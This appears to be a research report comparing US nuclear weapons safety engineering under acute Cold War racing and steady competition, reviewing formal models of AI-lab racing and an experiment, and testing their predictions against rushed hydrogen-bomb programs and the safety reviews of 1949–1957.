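# Safety Engineering in Weapons Programs Under Steady Competition and Acute Racing

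## What counts as safety, and how to tell an acute race from steady competition

Nuclear weapons safety is the engineering that keeps fires, crashes and handling mistakes from setting off a nuclear weapon. In the United States it developed during the Cold War, when the country and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of warheads. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, designed and produced the American weapons from 1947 to 1975 through a group of laboratories. One laboratory, Sandia in New Mexico, was responsible for the non-nuclear parts of warheads, including most safety devices. The armed services set the military requirements, and their crews flew, guarded and serviced the weapons.

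Rivalry could plausibly help or hurt safety work. A program that thinks its rival is about to pull ahead may field weapons before it has finished testing them. The same fear can also bring more funding and presidential attention, and safety engineers need both. The American program ran for more than four decades under pressure that rose and fell, so it allows a comparison. That comparison has a new audience now that companies building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are competing hard. But the comparison depends on how one defines "safety" and "race".

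### Safety, use control and reliability

Weapons engineers use "safety" narrowly. Nuclear detonation safety means keeping a weapon from producing a nuclear explosion by accident. Use control means preventing people without authority from using it. Reliability is the probability that it works in intended use. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by an engineer with three decades in the field, adds plutonium dispersal to these concerns. An accident can set off a weapon's conventional explosive and spread plutonium dust without a nuclear explosion. The public learned of that danger from bomber crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968.

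Progress on one of these aims does not necessarily bring progress on another. For example, a coded lock does not protect against fire, and a switch that stays open in a crash may not stop a thief.

The United States set reliability goals for its nuclear weapons before it set safety goals. In the 1940s it had enough fissile material for only a few bombs, so each one had to work, and designers at the Los Alamos laboratory aimed for fewer than one dud in 50,000 uses. By the early 1950s material was more plentiful, and a joint civilian and military committee relaxed the goal to one in 100. The first safety requirement was meant to protect the services' own people, and it allowed no more than one bomb in 1,000 to go off early enough to endanger the aircraft that dropped it. Nuclear detonation safety became a concern in the mid-1950s, and use control became a serious one late in the decade, as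 American weapons went to bases in other NATO countries. Early limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000. The later standard was one in a million per exposure to an accident, and it counted any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT as a detonation. Use control never had a comparable numerical standard, because the risk depends on who is trying to use the weapon and how.

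The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the conflict among these aims its usual name, the "always/never" problem. A nuclear weapon should always work when a legitimate authority orders its use and never work otherwise. An essay in War on the Rocks explains that these goals conflict at the level of command because deterrence seems to require that retaliation be certain even after a surprise attack, while political control requires that nobody can launch without an order. Weaver points out in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that they also conflict inside the weapon, because any feature that blocks an accidental detonation is one more part that can fail and leave the weapon a dud.

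Suppose, hypothetically, that a safety switch fails to close in one use out of 1,000. That failure rate alone would be fifty times the 1940s dud limit, but only a tenth of the relaxed limit. So the larger stockpile, itself a product of the rivalry, in principle allowed safety devices that the first designers could not have used. The services did not always agree. In the late 1950s, Sandia engineers wanted to put environmental sensing devices on ballistic missile warheads. These are safety switches that should stay open until the weapon experiences its intended flight. The Army objected, Weaver reports, that another switch would hurt reliability.

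In practice the program managed the conflict with thresholds. Stevens lists fourteen considerations that planners had to balance, including improving safety and control in peacetime and cutting reaction time in wartime. He also records a working principle that once a design met the agreed level of risk, it should earn no extra credit for being "safer", and the competition should move on to matters such as cost, size and weight. Under such a rule, how safe designs must be depends heavily on who sets the threshold and how hurried they are when they set it.

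### The sealed pit

In the first American weapons, the core of fissile material was separate from the rest of the bomb. The AEC kept custody of the core, and crews were to insert it only in preparation for war, in the aircraft's bomb bay. Stevens describes this control as "absolute, not probabilistic", barring deliberate misuse. A bomb without its core could burn, or its conventional explosive could go off, but it could not produce a nuclear explosion.

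The protection had limits. Some later designs carried the core on board with a mechanism to insert it in flight, which still gave a high degree of safety, though no longer an absolute one. The margin shrank as weapons came to hold more fissile material. Los Alamos calculations also found that some early weapons, once assembled, were not one-point safe. (One-point safety is the requirement that an accidental detonation starting at one point of the explosive give almost no nuclear yield.)

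In the mid-1950s designers turned to the sealed-pit weapon, a warhead stored with its nuclear material already inside. Stevens says the main attraction was better use of scarce fissile material, and he lists higher yields and shorter preparation before a strike among the needs behind the redesign. Weaver puts the change in the late 1950s. The dates may differ because of the lag between the first designs and a stockpile largely made up of them.

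Once a bomb had a sealed pit, nobody could make it safe by storing part of it separately. Aircraft carrying nuclear weapons had crashed repeatedly in the early 1950s with little risk of a nuclear explosion. With a sealed pit on board, safety in the same kind of crash depended on the bomb's switches and on how its explosive behaved.

Rivalry was only one cause of this. Stevens recalls that the services had accepted weapons that took time to prepare because they expected long warning of an enemy strike. That changed when they came to fear a surprise attack. Much of the safety engineering of the next three decades dealt with a hazard that the sealed pit had introduced. A count of safety devices from 1957 onward shows steady improvement but leaves out the protection that the program had just given up.

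### Dividing the Cold War

In an acute race, a program believes that a rival's next advance is imminent and decisive, and sets its schedule accordingly. In steady competition, rivals keep arming at a predictable pace without crisis deadlines. Because the distinction depends on beliefs and scheduling, neither the size of an arsenal nor the existence of deadlines is enough to tell the two apart. Sandia always worked to a delivery schedule based on a stockpile plan that the president approved every year, and Stevens says its staff treated the dates as absolute. In an acute race, the dates come instead from the belief that a rival is about to make a decisive advance.

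On this definition, the Cold War divides roughly into five periods. The first acute phase ran from the Soviet fission test of August 1949 to 1955, by which time both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) recounts how pressure for an American hydrogen bomb grew after the Soviet test. President Truman approved its development within five months. The second acute phase began in October 1957 with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and included the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Steady competition lasted from 1963 to 1979. A renewed build-up followed from 1980 to 1986, then an easing from 1987, when the two countries agreed to eliminate a class of missiles.

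The stockpile totals are a first check on these dates. The U.S. totals are official. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* covers the years to 1961, and the Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) covers those from 1962. The Soviet totals are estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reproduced in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a web page from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP. The percentages for bombers on alert come from the official history (1991) by Strategic Air Command, the Air Force command that operated the nuclear bombers and later the land-based missiles.

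| Years | Working label | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimates) | American bombers and tankers on ground alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–55 | Acute race | 170 to 2,422 | 1 to 200 | No standing alert |
| 1955–57 | Between phases | 2,422 to 5,543 | 200 to 660 | Trials from November 1956 |
| 1957–62 | Acute race | 5,543 to 25,540 | 660 to 3,322 | 11 percent in 1957, half by July 1961 |
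| 1963–79 | Steady competition | 28,133 to 24,138, with a peak of 31,255 in 1967 | 4,238 to 27,935 | Alert continues |
| 1980–86 | Renewed build-up | 24,104 to 23,317 | 30,062 to 45,000 | Alert continues |
| 1987–91 | Easing | 23,575 to 19,008 | 43,000 to 35,000 | Alert ends in September 1991 |

The American column supports a break in the early 1960s. Factories built more than 7,000 weapons a year in 1959 and 1960, or about twenty a day, counting only types that have since left service entirely. By 1968 the same count had fallen to 536.

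The stockpile figures do not support the idea of a lull between the two acute phases. The stockpile grew by about half each year from 1955 to 1957, faster in proportion than after Sputnik. Its total explosive power grew fastest during the supposed lull, rising about fiftyfold between 1954 and 1957 as hydrogen bombs arrived, and then more or less levelled off.

Alert levels fit the Sputnik phase well and are a good guide to when pressure rose, but a poor guide to when it eased. Ground alert, with bombs loaded and crews ready to take off within fifteen minutes, began on 1 October 1957, three days before Sputnik flew. Strategic Air Command had been briefing the idea since March 1956 because it worried about Soviet bombers, thermonuclear weapons and missiles. Sputnik therefore intensified a fear that planners already had, and one could defend a start date for the phase a year or more earlier.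 The share on alert reached 20 percent in 1959, a third in 1960 and half in July 1961. During the Cuban crisis the command armed all its bombers, and on 24 October 1962 it went to the readiness level just short of war. It returned to normal four weeks later, but normal still meant keeping loaded bombers at the end of runways, a practice that lasted until 28 September 1991.

Military spending fits this report's phases worst. Jennings (1974), a National War College study in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, counts an arms race only where one side's armaments grow by at least 5 percent a year for three years or more and its rival's do the same. By that test, there was an intense race in 1949–53 and a moderate one in 1961–68. Excluding war costs, American spending stayed roughly level after 1953, even after Sputnik. If Jennings is right, the first acute phase ended two years earlier than this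 report dates it, and the second started four years later.

A government can build warheads very quickly on a flat defense budget, because the budget also pays for soldiers, and Stevens recalls that national policy was to substitute nuclear weapons for massive conventional forces. Jennings's own series on public fear also doesn't match his spending dates. The share of Americans who expected war peaked around the winter of 1950–51, during the Korean War, fell through the later 1950s and rose sharply in 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit meeting collapsed. Still, his result is useful evidence that "acute" describes the nuclear program in 1957–62 much better than the American military effort as a whole.

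Historians of the weapons program have also divided the period at other points. Wainstein and Moriarty, in *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, divide it at the end of 1953. Stevens remembers the "crisis mood" at the time of Sputnik but does not begin a new period there. He does begin one after 1963, and his heading for 1964–68, "The Level-of-Effort Years", comes close to a definition of steady competition.

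Tensions could spike and arsenals could grow even during steady competition. When Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the share of Americans who thought a peaceful settlement with Moscow impossible rose from 37 to 50 percent, then began to fall within weeks. The Soviet stockpile grew more than sixfold between 1963 and 1979, with annual growth rising gradually from about 900 warheads to about 2,500. That pace was predictable from Washington, but Soviet weapon builders were well behind in numbers until the late 1970s, so the same phase could have been steady for the American program and acute for theirs.

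The label for 1980–86 is the weakest of the set. American warhead numbers fell slowly, and the estimated Soviet additions of 1981–85 were smaller each year than those of 1978 and 1979. The Soviet series then jumps by almost 6,000 in 1986, which looks more like a revised estimate than a year's production. *Racing Towards Risk* (Caughley 2025), which draws on a later count by the same two researchers, gives 40,000 for that year instead of 45,000. American military spending did grow in the early 1980s, as did the effort on both sides to replace older missiles and bombers. Relations were hostile and money was plentiful, but the warhead figures show nothing like the surges of the 1950s, so evidence from these years is best kept separate from evidence about acute racing.

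The dates are firm enough to classify decisions made well inside a phase, such as those of 1951, 1960 or 1970. A safety measure from 1956 or 1963 could belong to either of two neighbouring phases, and any argument that depends on which one is weak.

### What to count, and what gets in the way

No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, so nobody can measure safety by counting such detonations. Weaver writes that in the late 1960s, too few weapons had been through accidents for Sandia's own safety group to calculate meaningfully how the rest would fare. The remaining evidence is the safety work itself, which includes the features engineers designed, the tests they carried out, and the features technicians actually installed in weapons.

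These can move separately because different people pay for them and approve them. Design work depended on laboratory budgets, and according to Stevens, funding for weapons research and development stayed roughly constant in real terms for decades after 1958, in both crises and calmer periods. Nuclear testing also depended on diplomacy, and the first moratorium on full-scale tests began in 1958, in the middle of an otherwise acute phase. Installation required agreement from the services and money from Congress. Weaver says that in the 1970s and 1980s this routinely took years or even decades, even for improvements that design engineers thought urgent. Sandia had moved faster earlier, as Stevens dates the arrival of environmental sensing devices for warheads to 1958 and their retrofit into weapons already in service to 1959–61. A historian who read laboratory reports could therefore reach the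 opposite view of a decade from one who inspected the deployed weapons.

Time is the hardest confounder to remove. Both acute phases came early, when engineers knew less about how components behave in a fire and had fewer ways of finding out. Comparing acute years with steady ones therefore also compares immature technology with mature technology, however the periods are dated. A partial remedy is to look for changes of pace within a few years of each other, or for programs that faced the same rival at the same time and behaved differently.

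The American stockpile was also 150 times as large in 1962 as in 1949, so more accidents were likely even if each weapon had been just as safe as before. The lessons of accidents took years to apply. A crash under acute pressure in 1961 could lead to a device that entered service in the calm of the 1970s, and crediting that device to steady competition would be misleading about its cause.

The records are also less complete for Russia and China than for the United States. Washington published its yearly totals partly in the hope that both countries would do the same, but Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) noted two months later that only Britain had followed. The Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) warns of "a great deal of uncertainty", especially about shorter-range Soviet weapons. If outsiders cannot count the warheads, they have little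 hope of knowing how many had a given safety switch or how many crashes went unreported, so Soviet silence is not evidence that the weapons were either safe or unsafe.

The American record also has gaps. The Energy Department could not find its documents on the dismantling of as many as 30,000 bombs between 1945 and 1975, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Bomb Records Are Lost, U.S. Says*. Much of the public information about safety comes from people who worked at Sandia and were proud of it. Stevens, the most detailed of these sources, wrote two versions of his history, and he says only the classified one gives the outcomes of certain contentious events.

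## What models and laboratory experiments predict about racing and safety

Several mathematical models explain how competition could lead people to neglect the safety of a dangerous technology, even when an accident would hurt them too. Most of the modellers had AI in mind, but the reasoning applies to any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever gets it first. Some of the models predict that more rivalry leads to more care under certain conditions, so it matters which conditions held in the weapons programs.

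### Why a team would skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build a powerful new technology. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the technology works as intended. If it does not, a disaster hits every team alike. A team that lowers its safety level from 0.6 to 0.5 therefore raises its score by 0.1, but if it wins, the risk of disaster is 50% instead of 40%.

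A team takes such a risk because it dislikes losing. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus a quantity called enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins and has no reason to cut safety precautions. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

In the paper's model, when two teams know each other's capability, the leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to overtake. That level equals the leader's lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, it is 0.2. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1, which would give it about a 0.1 chance of success. If it concedes, the leader has a 0.2 chance of success, and the second team values the leader's success at half its own, so conceding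 is also worth 0.1. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.3, the second team would have overtaken, because it could have won with a safety level of almost 0.2, while conceding would have been worth only 0.15.

With a lead of 0.4, the same calculation gives a safety level of 0.8, and with a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader takes full precautions. The probability of disaster thus falls from 80 to 20 percent as the lead grows from 0.1 to 0.4, with the technology and the hostility between the teams unchanged.

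The results also depend on what the teams know. The paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones neglect safety, so a reckless team wins only if all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, two strong teams with similar capabilities are enough to produce a reckless winner. Armstrong and colleagues therefore describe information as a hazard. But keeping capabilities private is sometimes riskier. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the formulas give a 67 percent risk when capabilities are public and 78 percent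 when they are private. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when capabilities are private and vary widely, because a larger field is more likely to include a team strong enough to be careful.

### When it helps to know a rival's progress

In that model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this assumption with a weighted lottery between two states and called the weight "decisiveness". When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and a weak state may well win. When it is very high, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues, including the rule about the leader's safety.

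If one of two evenly matched states gives up 0.1 of safety, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 62 percent at a decisiveness of 5, and to 88 percent at a decisiveness of 20. The added risk is the same in both cases, so the temptation to give up safety is much greater at 20. Risk therefore rises with decisiveness whenever states do not know each other's capabilities. When they do, the proof establishes only that risk is higher at maximum decisiveness, where the outcome is certain, than at minimum decisiveness, where it is pure luck.

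Knowing a rival's progress can increase or reduce safety. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, because the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, open information is safer than secrecy until decisiveness passes about 6, when the second effect outweighs the first. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and high toward the end. If they are right, openness about capabilities improves safety at first but becomes dangerous as the technology nears completion.

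In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, enmity never improves safety. In a highly decisive race, risk can come close to its maximum while enmity is still fairly low. Risk also rises if the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too. The researchers explain this as a problem of shared benefits. Each state bears the full loss of performance from its own caution, but that caution now provides only part of the overall safety.

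The paper's historical examples are less convincing than its mathematics. It uses the space race as an example of a close, open contest, and South Africa's secret nuclear program as an example of one in which rivals did not know how near they were. Its example of a race in which one side believed it was losing is the American missile build-up, which followed intelligence estimates that wrongly put the Soviet Union far ahead. But "risk" in that case means that the United States built many missiles quickly, and the paper offers no evidence on whether engineers tested them less or left out safety features. The atomic bomb is a better example. American scientists still published important results on fission when a bomb was a remote prospect, and became secretive as success looked more likely. They later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller and others still had some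 fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. Rivalry explains only part of this, because according to the paper's own note, the project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany had clearly lost.

A laggard's behavior also depends on how far behind it is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled states that can either use a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. A laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile, waits unless it catches up. A hostile laggard close behind the leader is willing to use the technology early despite the risk, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In this model, closer races are therefore not always more dangerous.

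### Speed, money and a shared hazard

A model of a contest with a single finish does not fit the Cold War well, because both sides kept arming for forty years. Three models from 2026 are about companies developing AI, but they add features that a long arms competition also has, such as a choice of pace and a limited budget.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate whatever the firms do. While the leading firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, the firms race, and no equilibrium of the basic model keeps them permanently at the pace of safety knowledge. If the danger is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing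 down for a while even if its rival never does.

Between these levels, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one worked example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. The same slowdown leaves the leader better off if the rival eases off after catching up. Even in the cautious equilibrium, only the leader pauses, while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up.

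Secrecy works differently here than in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where two close competitors in a single contest would be tempted to cut corners if they knew each other's progress. In a long contest, that knowledge can help them enforce a slower pace. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds, so at intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives only if the delay is short.

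Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the danger of racing. In the paper's scenario, three competing laboratories get through a critical period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research effort, they take 69 months and the probability is 4.1 percent. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's worked example and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose to race at that speed.

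In the model, laboratories hurry partly because they want the prize, and partly because each counts only its own share of the losses that its speed may cause. The contest for the prize explains 65 percent of the gap in risk, averaged over the two orders in which these motives can be removed. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the prize's share drops to 44 percent. Forcing every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the baseline, lowers the risk only from 75 to 53.6 percent, far less than the common rule achieves. Haste raises the risk in this model mainly by leaving too little time to learn, and more computing power for safety cannot fully make up for that. A weapons program in an acute race might have the same problem if it received money for safety but also an impossible delivery date.

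*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed total among more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Beyond a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value, because each would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway. Richer firms always arrive sooner, but whether they are also safer depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold. According to a summary from the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can then afford both speed and safety. The nuclear competition had two main participants and generous budgets. On this reasoning, the money that came with a Soviet scare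 could have helped American safety work even though the deadlines hurt it.

The two papers differ on how much one competitor can achieve by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly can induce its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's scenario, the rivals slow down only partly, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all laboratories.

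### An experiment with paired players

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and included 338 of them in the main analysis. Pairs of players acted as rival companies. In each round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

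Playing unsafe put a winner's earnings at risk, but not a loser's. A winner who had always played unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance, depending on the group, of losing everything earned in the game. A winner who had played unsafe half the time had half that chance.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90 percent chose unsafe development as often as those with a maximum of 60 percent, about 56 percent of the time in both groups. Players' appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices either. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But 69 percent of the players in that group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group, and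 the difference in unsafe choices is not statistically significant in the regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analyses that followed these failures. The clearest pattern in them is imitation, with the odds of an unsafe choice about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. In a second statistical model, which accounts for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others, the effect is much smaller and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

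The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of unsafe play. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe themselves, the estimate reverses, with those ahead more likely to play unsafe again. The rules also favored unsafe play from behind, since a player who was going to lose anyway had no winnings to risk.

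The experiment cannot show whether competition itself made people less careful, because every player in every group had a competitor and the same prize to win. The setbacks were also private, whereas the theoretical models concern disasters that everyone shares. The imitation result is still suggestive, because players responded more clearly to what the other side was doing than to the size of the danger.

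### Predictions for the weapons record

Real weapons programs differed from the models in ways that should have protected safety. A disaster in the models either ends the contest or ruins its outcome for everyone. Most weapons accidents were far smaller and mainly harmed the side that had them. A crash that grounds a fleet or delays a delivery sets that side back in the race, so even a ruthless competitor has a selfish reason to take care. The models also leave out voters, newspapers and allied governments, which might demand changes after a frightening accident. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues comes closest to capturing these differences, because it allows a disaster to harm some governments more than others.

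The other large omission is how organizations make decisions. The models treat each team as a single decision-maker who trades safety against performance, usually point for point. The American program divided these decisions among the AEC, the armed services and Sandia, which had its own safety engineers, and safety required less sacrifice as the stockpile grew.

With those reservations, the models make three predictions that can be tested against the record. The first is that closer races should reduce safety. The models concern the race for the next technology, and those margins were thin. The first American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests, in 1952 and 1953, were about a year apart. Judged by warhead counts, the prediction would look wrong, because the United States was far ahead throughout both acute phases and so should have been very careful. A fairer test is whether safety suffered in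 the weapons that each side was hurrying to field first, and whether it recovered when the hurry ended.

One prediction is that laggards cut safety more than leaders do. In the decisive race with known capabilities, the laggard's safety level is the leader's multiplied by 1 minus enmity, so at an enmity of 0.5 it is half as high. Stafford and colleagues would expect this only of a hostile laggard with a realistic chance of catching up, which describes the Soviet Union for much of the period. This prediction is the hardest to check because Moscow published so little. Evidence from the American program can partly substitute in fields where the program's own leaders thought they were behind.

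Finally, a team in these models acts on what it knows or guesses about its rival, so a mistaken estimate has the same effect on its choices as a correct one. If that holds for weapons, American safety decisions should have followed intelligence estimates, even those that later proved false, such as the missile gap of the late 1950s. Pressure to cut corners should then have eased when Washington corrected such an estimate, even if nothing had changed in the Soviet Union.

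## Rushed warheads and the safety reviews that followed, 1949–1960

If deadlines hurt safety, the harm should be easiest to find in the weapons that a program rushed the most. The American program formally called these emergency-capability weapons, meaning early versions that went into the stockpile before engineers had finished developing them. According to the glossary in Sandia's *History of the Mk 49 Warhead* (1968), such crash programs generally produced "weapons of lower quality or hand-made items".

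### Hydrogen bombs fielded unfinished

Los Alamos and Sandia proposed an emergency-capability hydrogen bomb in May 1952, six months before the first full-scale test of a hydrogen device. According to *History of the Early Thermonuclear Weapons* (1967), another internal Sandia account, the two laboratories were willing to do without "gold-plated" engineering, trials under service conditions and reliability data, and trained scientists and engineers would have to assemble the bomb. The laboratories also left out the mechanism for inserting the nuclear core in flight, so the core presumably had to be in place before takeoff.

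Officials hurried because they feared a Soviet lead. They thought that if the Soviet Union had a deliverable hydrogen bomb first, the American advantage would shrink and Soviet policy might change. In their view, this danger alone justified "considerable technical risk" and a great deal of money, which is the belief that defines an acute race.

The first type entered the stockpile in February 1954. A second type, which Sandia built by hand, followed in May, and engineers did not begin drop-testing its parachute until November. The specification for the Mk 15, a hydrogen bomb developed through the regular process at about the same time, included an insertion mechanism from January 1954. Engineers dropped complete Mk 15s onto concrete, ran them down a ramp into a wall and subjected them to the jolts of railway handling.

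When designers developed the emergency bombs, the aircrews' safety was an obvious concern, but an accidental nuclear explosion was not yet one. The designers' studies showed that neither of the two bombers able to carry the first type would escape the explosion if the bomb fell freely, so they added a parachute to slow it down and had made 49 test drops by March 1954.

The first type left service in October 1954. A new version of the second type, with the missing mechanism added "for increased safety", appeared in March 1955, and by September technicians had converted all the older bombs. The hurried weapons were therefore less safe than the regular ones, as the racing models predict, but the gap closed within sixteen months even though the pressure had not eased. The Soviet Union had announced a hydrogen explosion in August 1953, and American plans called for heavy production from late 1954.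 Before the gap closed, the practical danger was probably small, since no bombers were yet standing alert.

Britain had a similar experience after its government decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb. Its military chiefs wanted an interim weapon with the power of a million tons of TNT. The resulting bomb, Violet Club, combined parts of two other designs and copied the shape of an older bomb to save time and money. According to LABRATS, a group that campaigns for people affected by nuclear tests, both parent designs were inherently unstable. Engineers added a "hastily devised" safety mechanism to compensate, but it was inadequate in several scenarios, and the Royal Air Force was dissatisfied with the weapon.

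British designers worked under intense political pressure. *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy*, an archival study from the London defense institute RUSI, describes how the government rushed to celebrate the first British hydrogen bomb test, on 15 May 1957. It announced a result in the megaton range before anyone had confirmed the figures, and the disappointing truth stayed secret until 1993. The episode concerns publicity, not safety, but it gives an idea of the pressure on the designers.

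Violet Club fits the prediction that countries behind in a race cut safety more than the leaders do, since Britain was the third country to attempt a hydrogen bomb. But one weapon is weak evidence, and a small program with few specialists might have produced the same bomb without any race. The United States had also accepted an unfinished bomb while it was ahead, because it feared losing its lead.

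### Deadlines at the design bench

Most American weapons of the early 1950s went through regular development, where the effects of rushing are harder to see. Stevens writes that Sandia's workload "virtually exploded" in 1950 as smaller and more efficient nuclear designs went into bombs and missiles. The laboratory could not hire electrical specialists fast enough. It ran each weapon as a separate project whose leaders chose its electrical system.

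In April 1952 Sandia formed a coordinating group of project supervisors, mostly to prevent duplicated work and save development time. None of the five tasks in its charter mentioned safety, and neither did the two agreements of January 1953 that governed how the AEC and the Defense Department divided weapons work. Because the cores were stored separately, people thought of safety as a concern for wartime, when crews assembled the weapons.

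Assembly could be dangerous even without a nuclear explosion. Stevens, then an Army warhead specialist, watched a training exercise in 1952 or 1953 in which a technician noticed a wrong reading and did what he believed would make the weapon safe. The detonators fired, but it was a practice weapon with no live explosive. In a real one, hundreds of pounds of explosive would have gone off and killed everyone in the storage bunker. By Stevens's account, the incident was reported by a group of enraged officers who confronted a Sandia supervisor. He never learned what, if anything, the designers changed.

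The clearest case of schedule pressure on a safety device dates from 1954. Delfred Olson, an engineer on a hydrogen bomb project, was struggling to get one of the bomb's safety switches ready for production, and the switch had become the part most likely to make Sandia miss its delivery date. Robert Poole, the vice president for development, told him at a program review that a delay was unacceptable. Stevens takes this to mean that management would have accepted "some degradation in safety" to stay on schedule. Olson and his colleagues fixed the switch in time, so no such compromise was needed.

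Stevens reports the story as Olson remembered it, but the blunt wording about safety is Stevens's own. Both men later specialized in weapons safety and may have remembered management as more indifferent than it was. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtained Stevens's history through a freedom of information request, values his perspective but says a complete history would need more on other organizations, such as AEC headquarters and the military commands.

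Race pressure is also hard to distinguish from Sandia's ordinary habits, because the laboratory's standing depended on its delivery record in calm years as well. When a later government review challenged that record, two Sandia engineers compiled a documented account attributing every slip to other agencies. Still, the bomb project was officially urgent in 1954, and the episode shows how a national deadline could lead to an instruction to an individual engineer about a switch.

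Such switches soon became much more important. Crews had installed the older batteries only when preparing for a strike, because the batteries needed charging and lasted less than a month. In September 1954 Sandia committed to a new type that could stay inside a weapon indefinitely. Engineers called the result a "wooden bomb" because in principle it needed no more care than a piece of wood. Once designers combined the new battery with the sealed pit, a weapon in storage contained everything needed for a nuclear explosion.

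The coordinating group spent much of 1955 arguing about how to compensate. Donald Cotter, one of the project leaders, wanted a switch that would sense whether a bomb was on its way to a target. He also wanted two arming switches, each with a safe position, while his colleague Lee Hollingsworth thought one was enough. Neither could overrule the other, and both arrangements went into the stockpile. The difference mattered when a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961. Stevens points to another weakness, that the people judging the safety of the designs were also responsible for delivering them.

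The W25, the first sealed-pit warhead, was meant for the Genie, a missile that American interceptors would fire at enemy aircraft. An emergency-capability version appeared in December 1956 without some parts of its electrical system, though the missing parts were not necessarily safety devices. Regular production began the next month, so the program had accepted an incomplete warhead to gain a few weeks.

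### Reviews that began before Sputnik

The W25 worried Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force. He had been president of Sandia in 1952 and 1953 and had fought to keep weapons' electrical systems under Sandia's control. By the time he returned for a briefing in early 1957, the laboratories had introduced both the sealed pit and all-electric safety devices. He reportedly doubted that the combination was safe on a missile carried by fighter aircraft.

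His concern led to the first outside review. On 8 February 1957 the military's joint agency for nuclear weapons set up a board of officers under Navy captain William Klee, who was apparently close to retirement. The Klee Committee examined fourteen sealed-pit projects in development and issued its report 45 days later. It made eighteen recommendations, some calling for fundamental changes to Sandia's designs.

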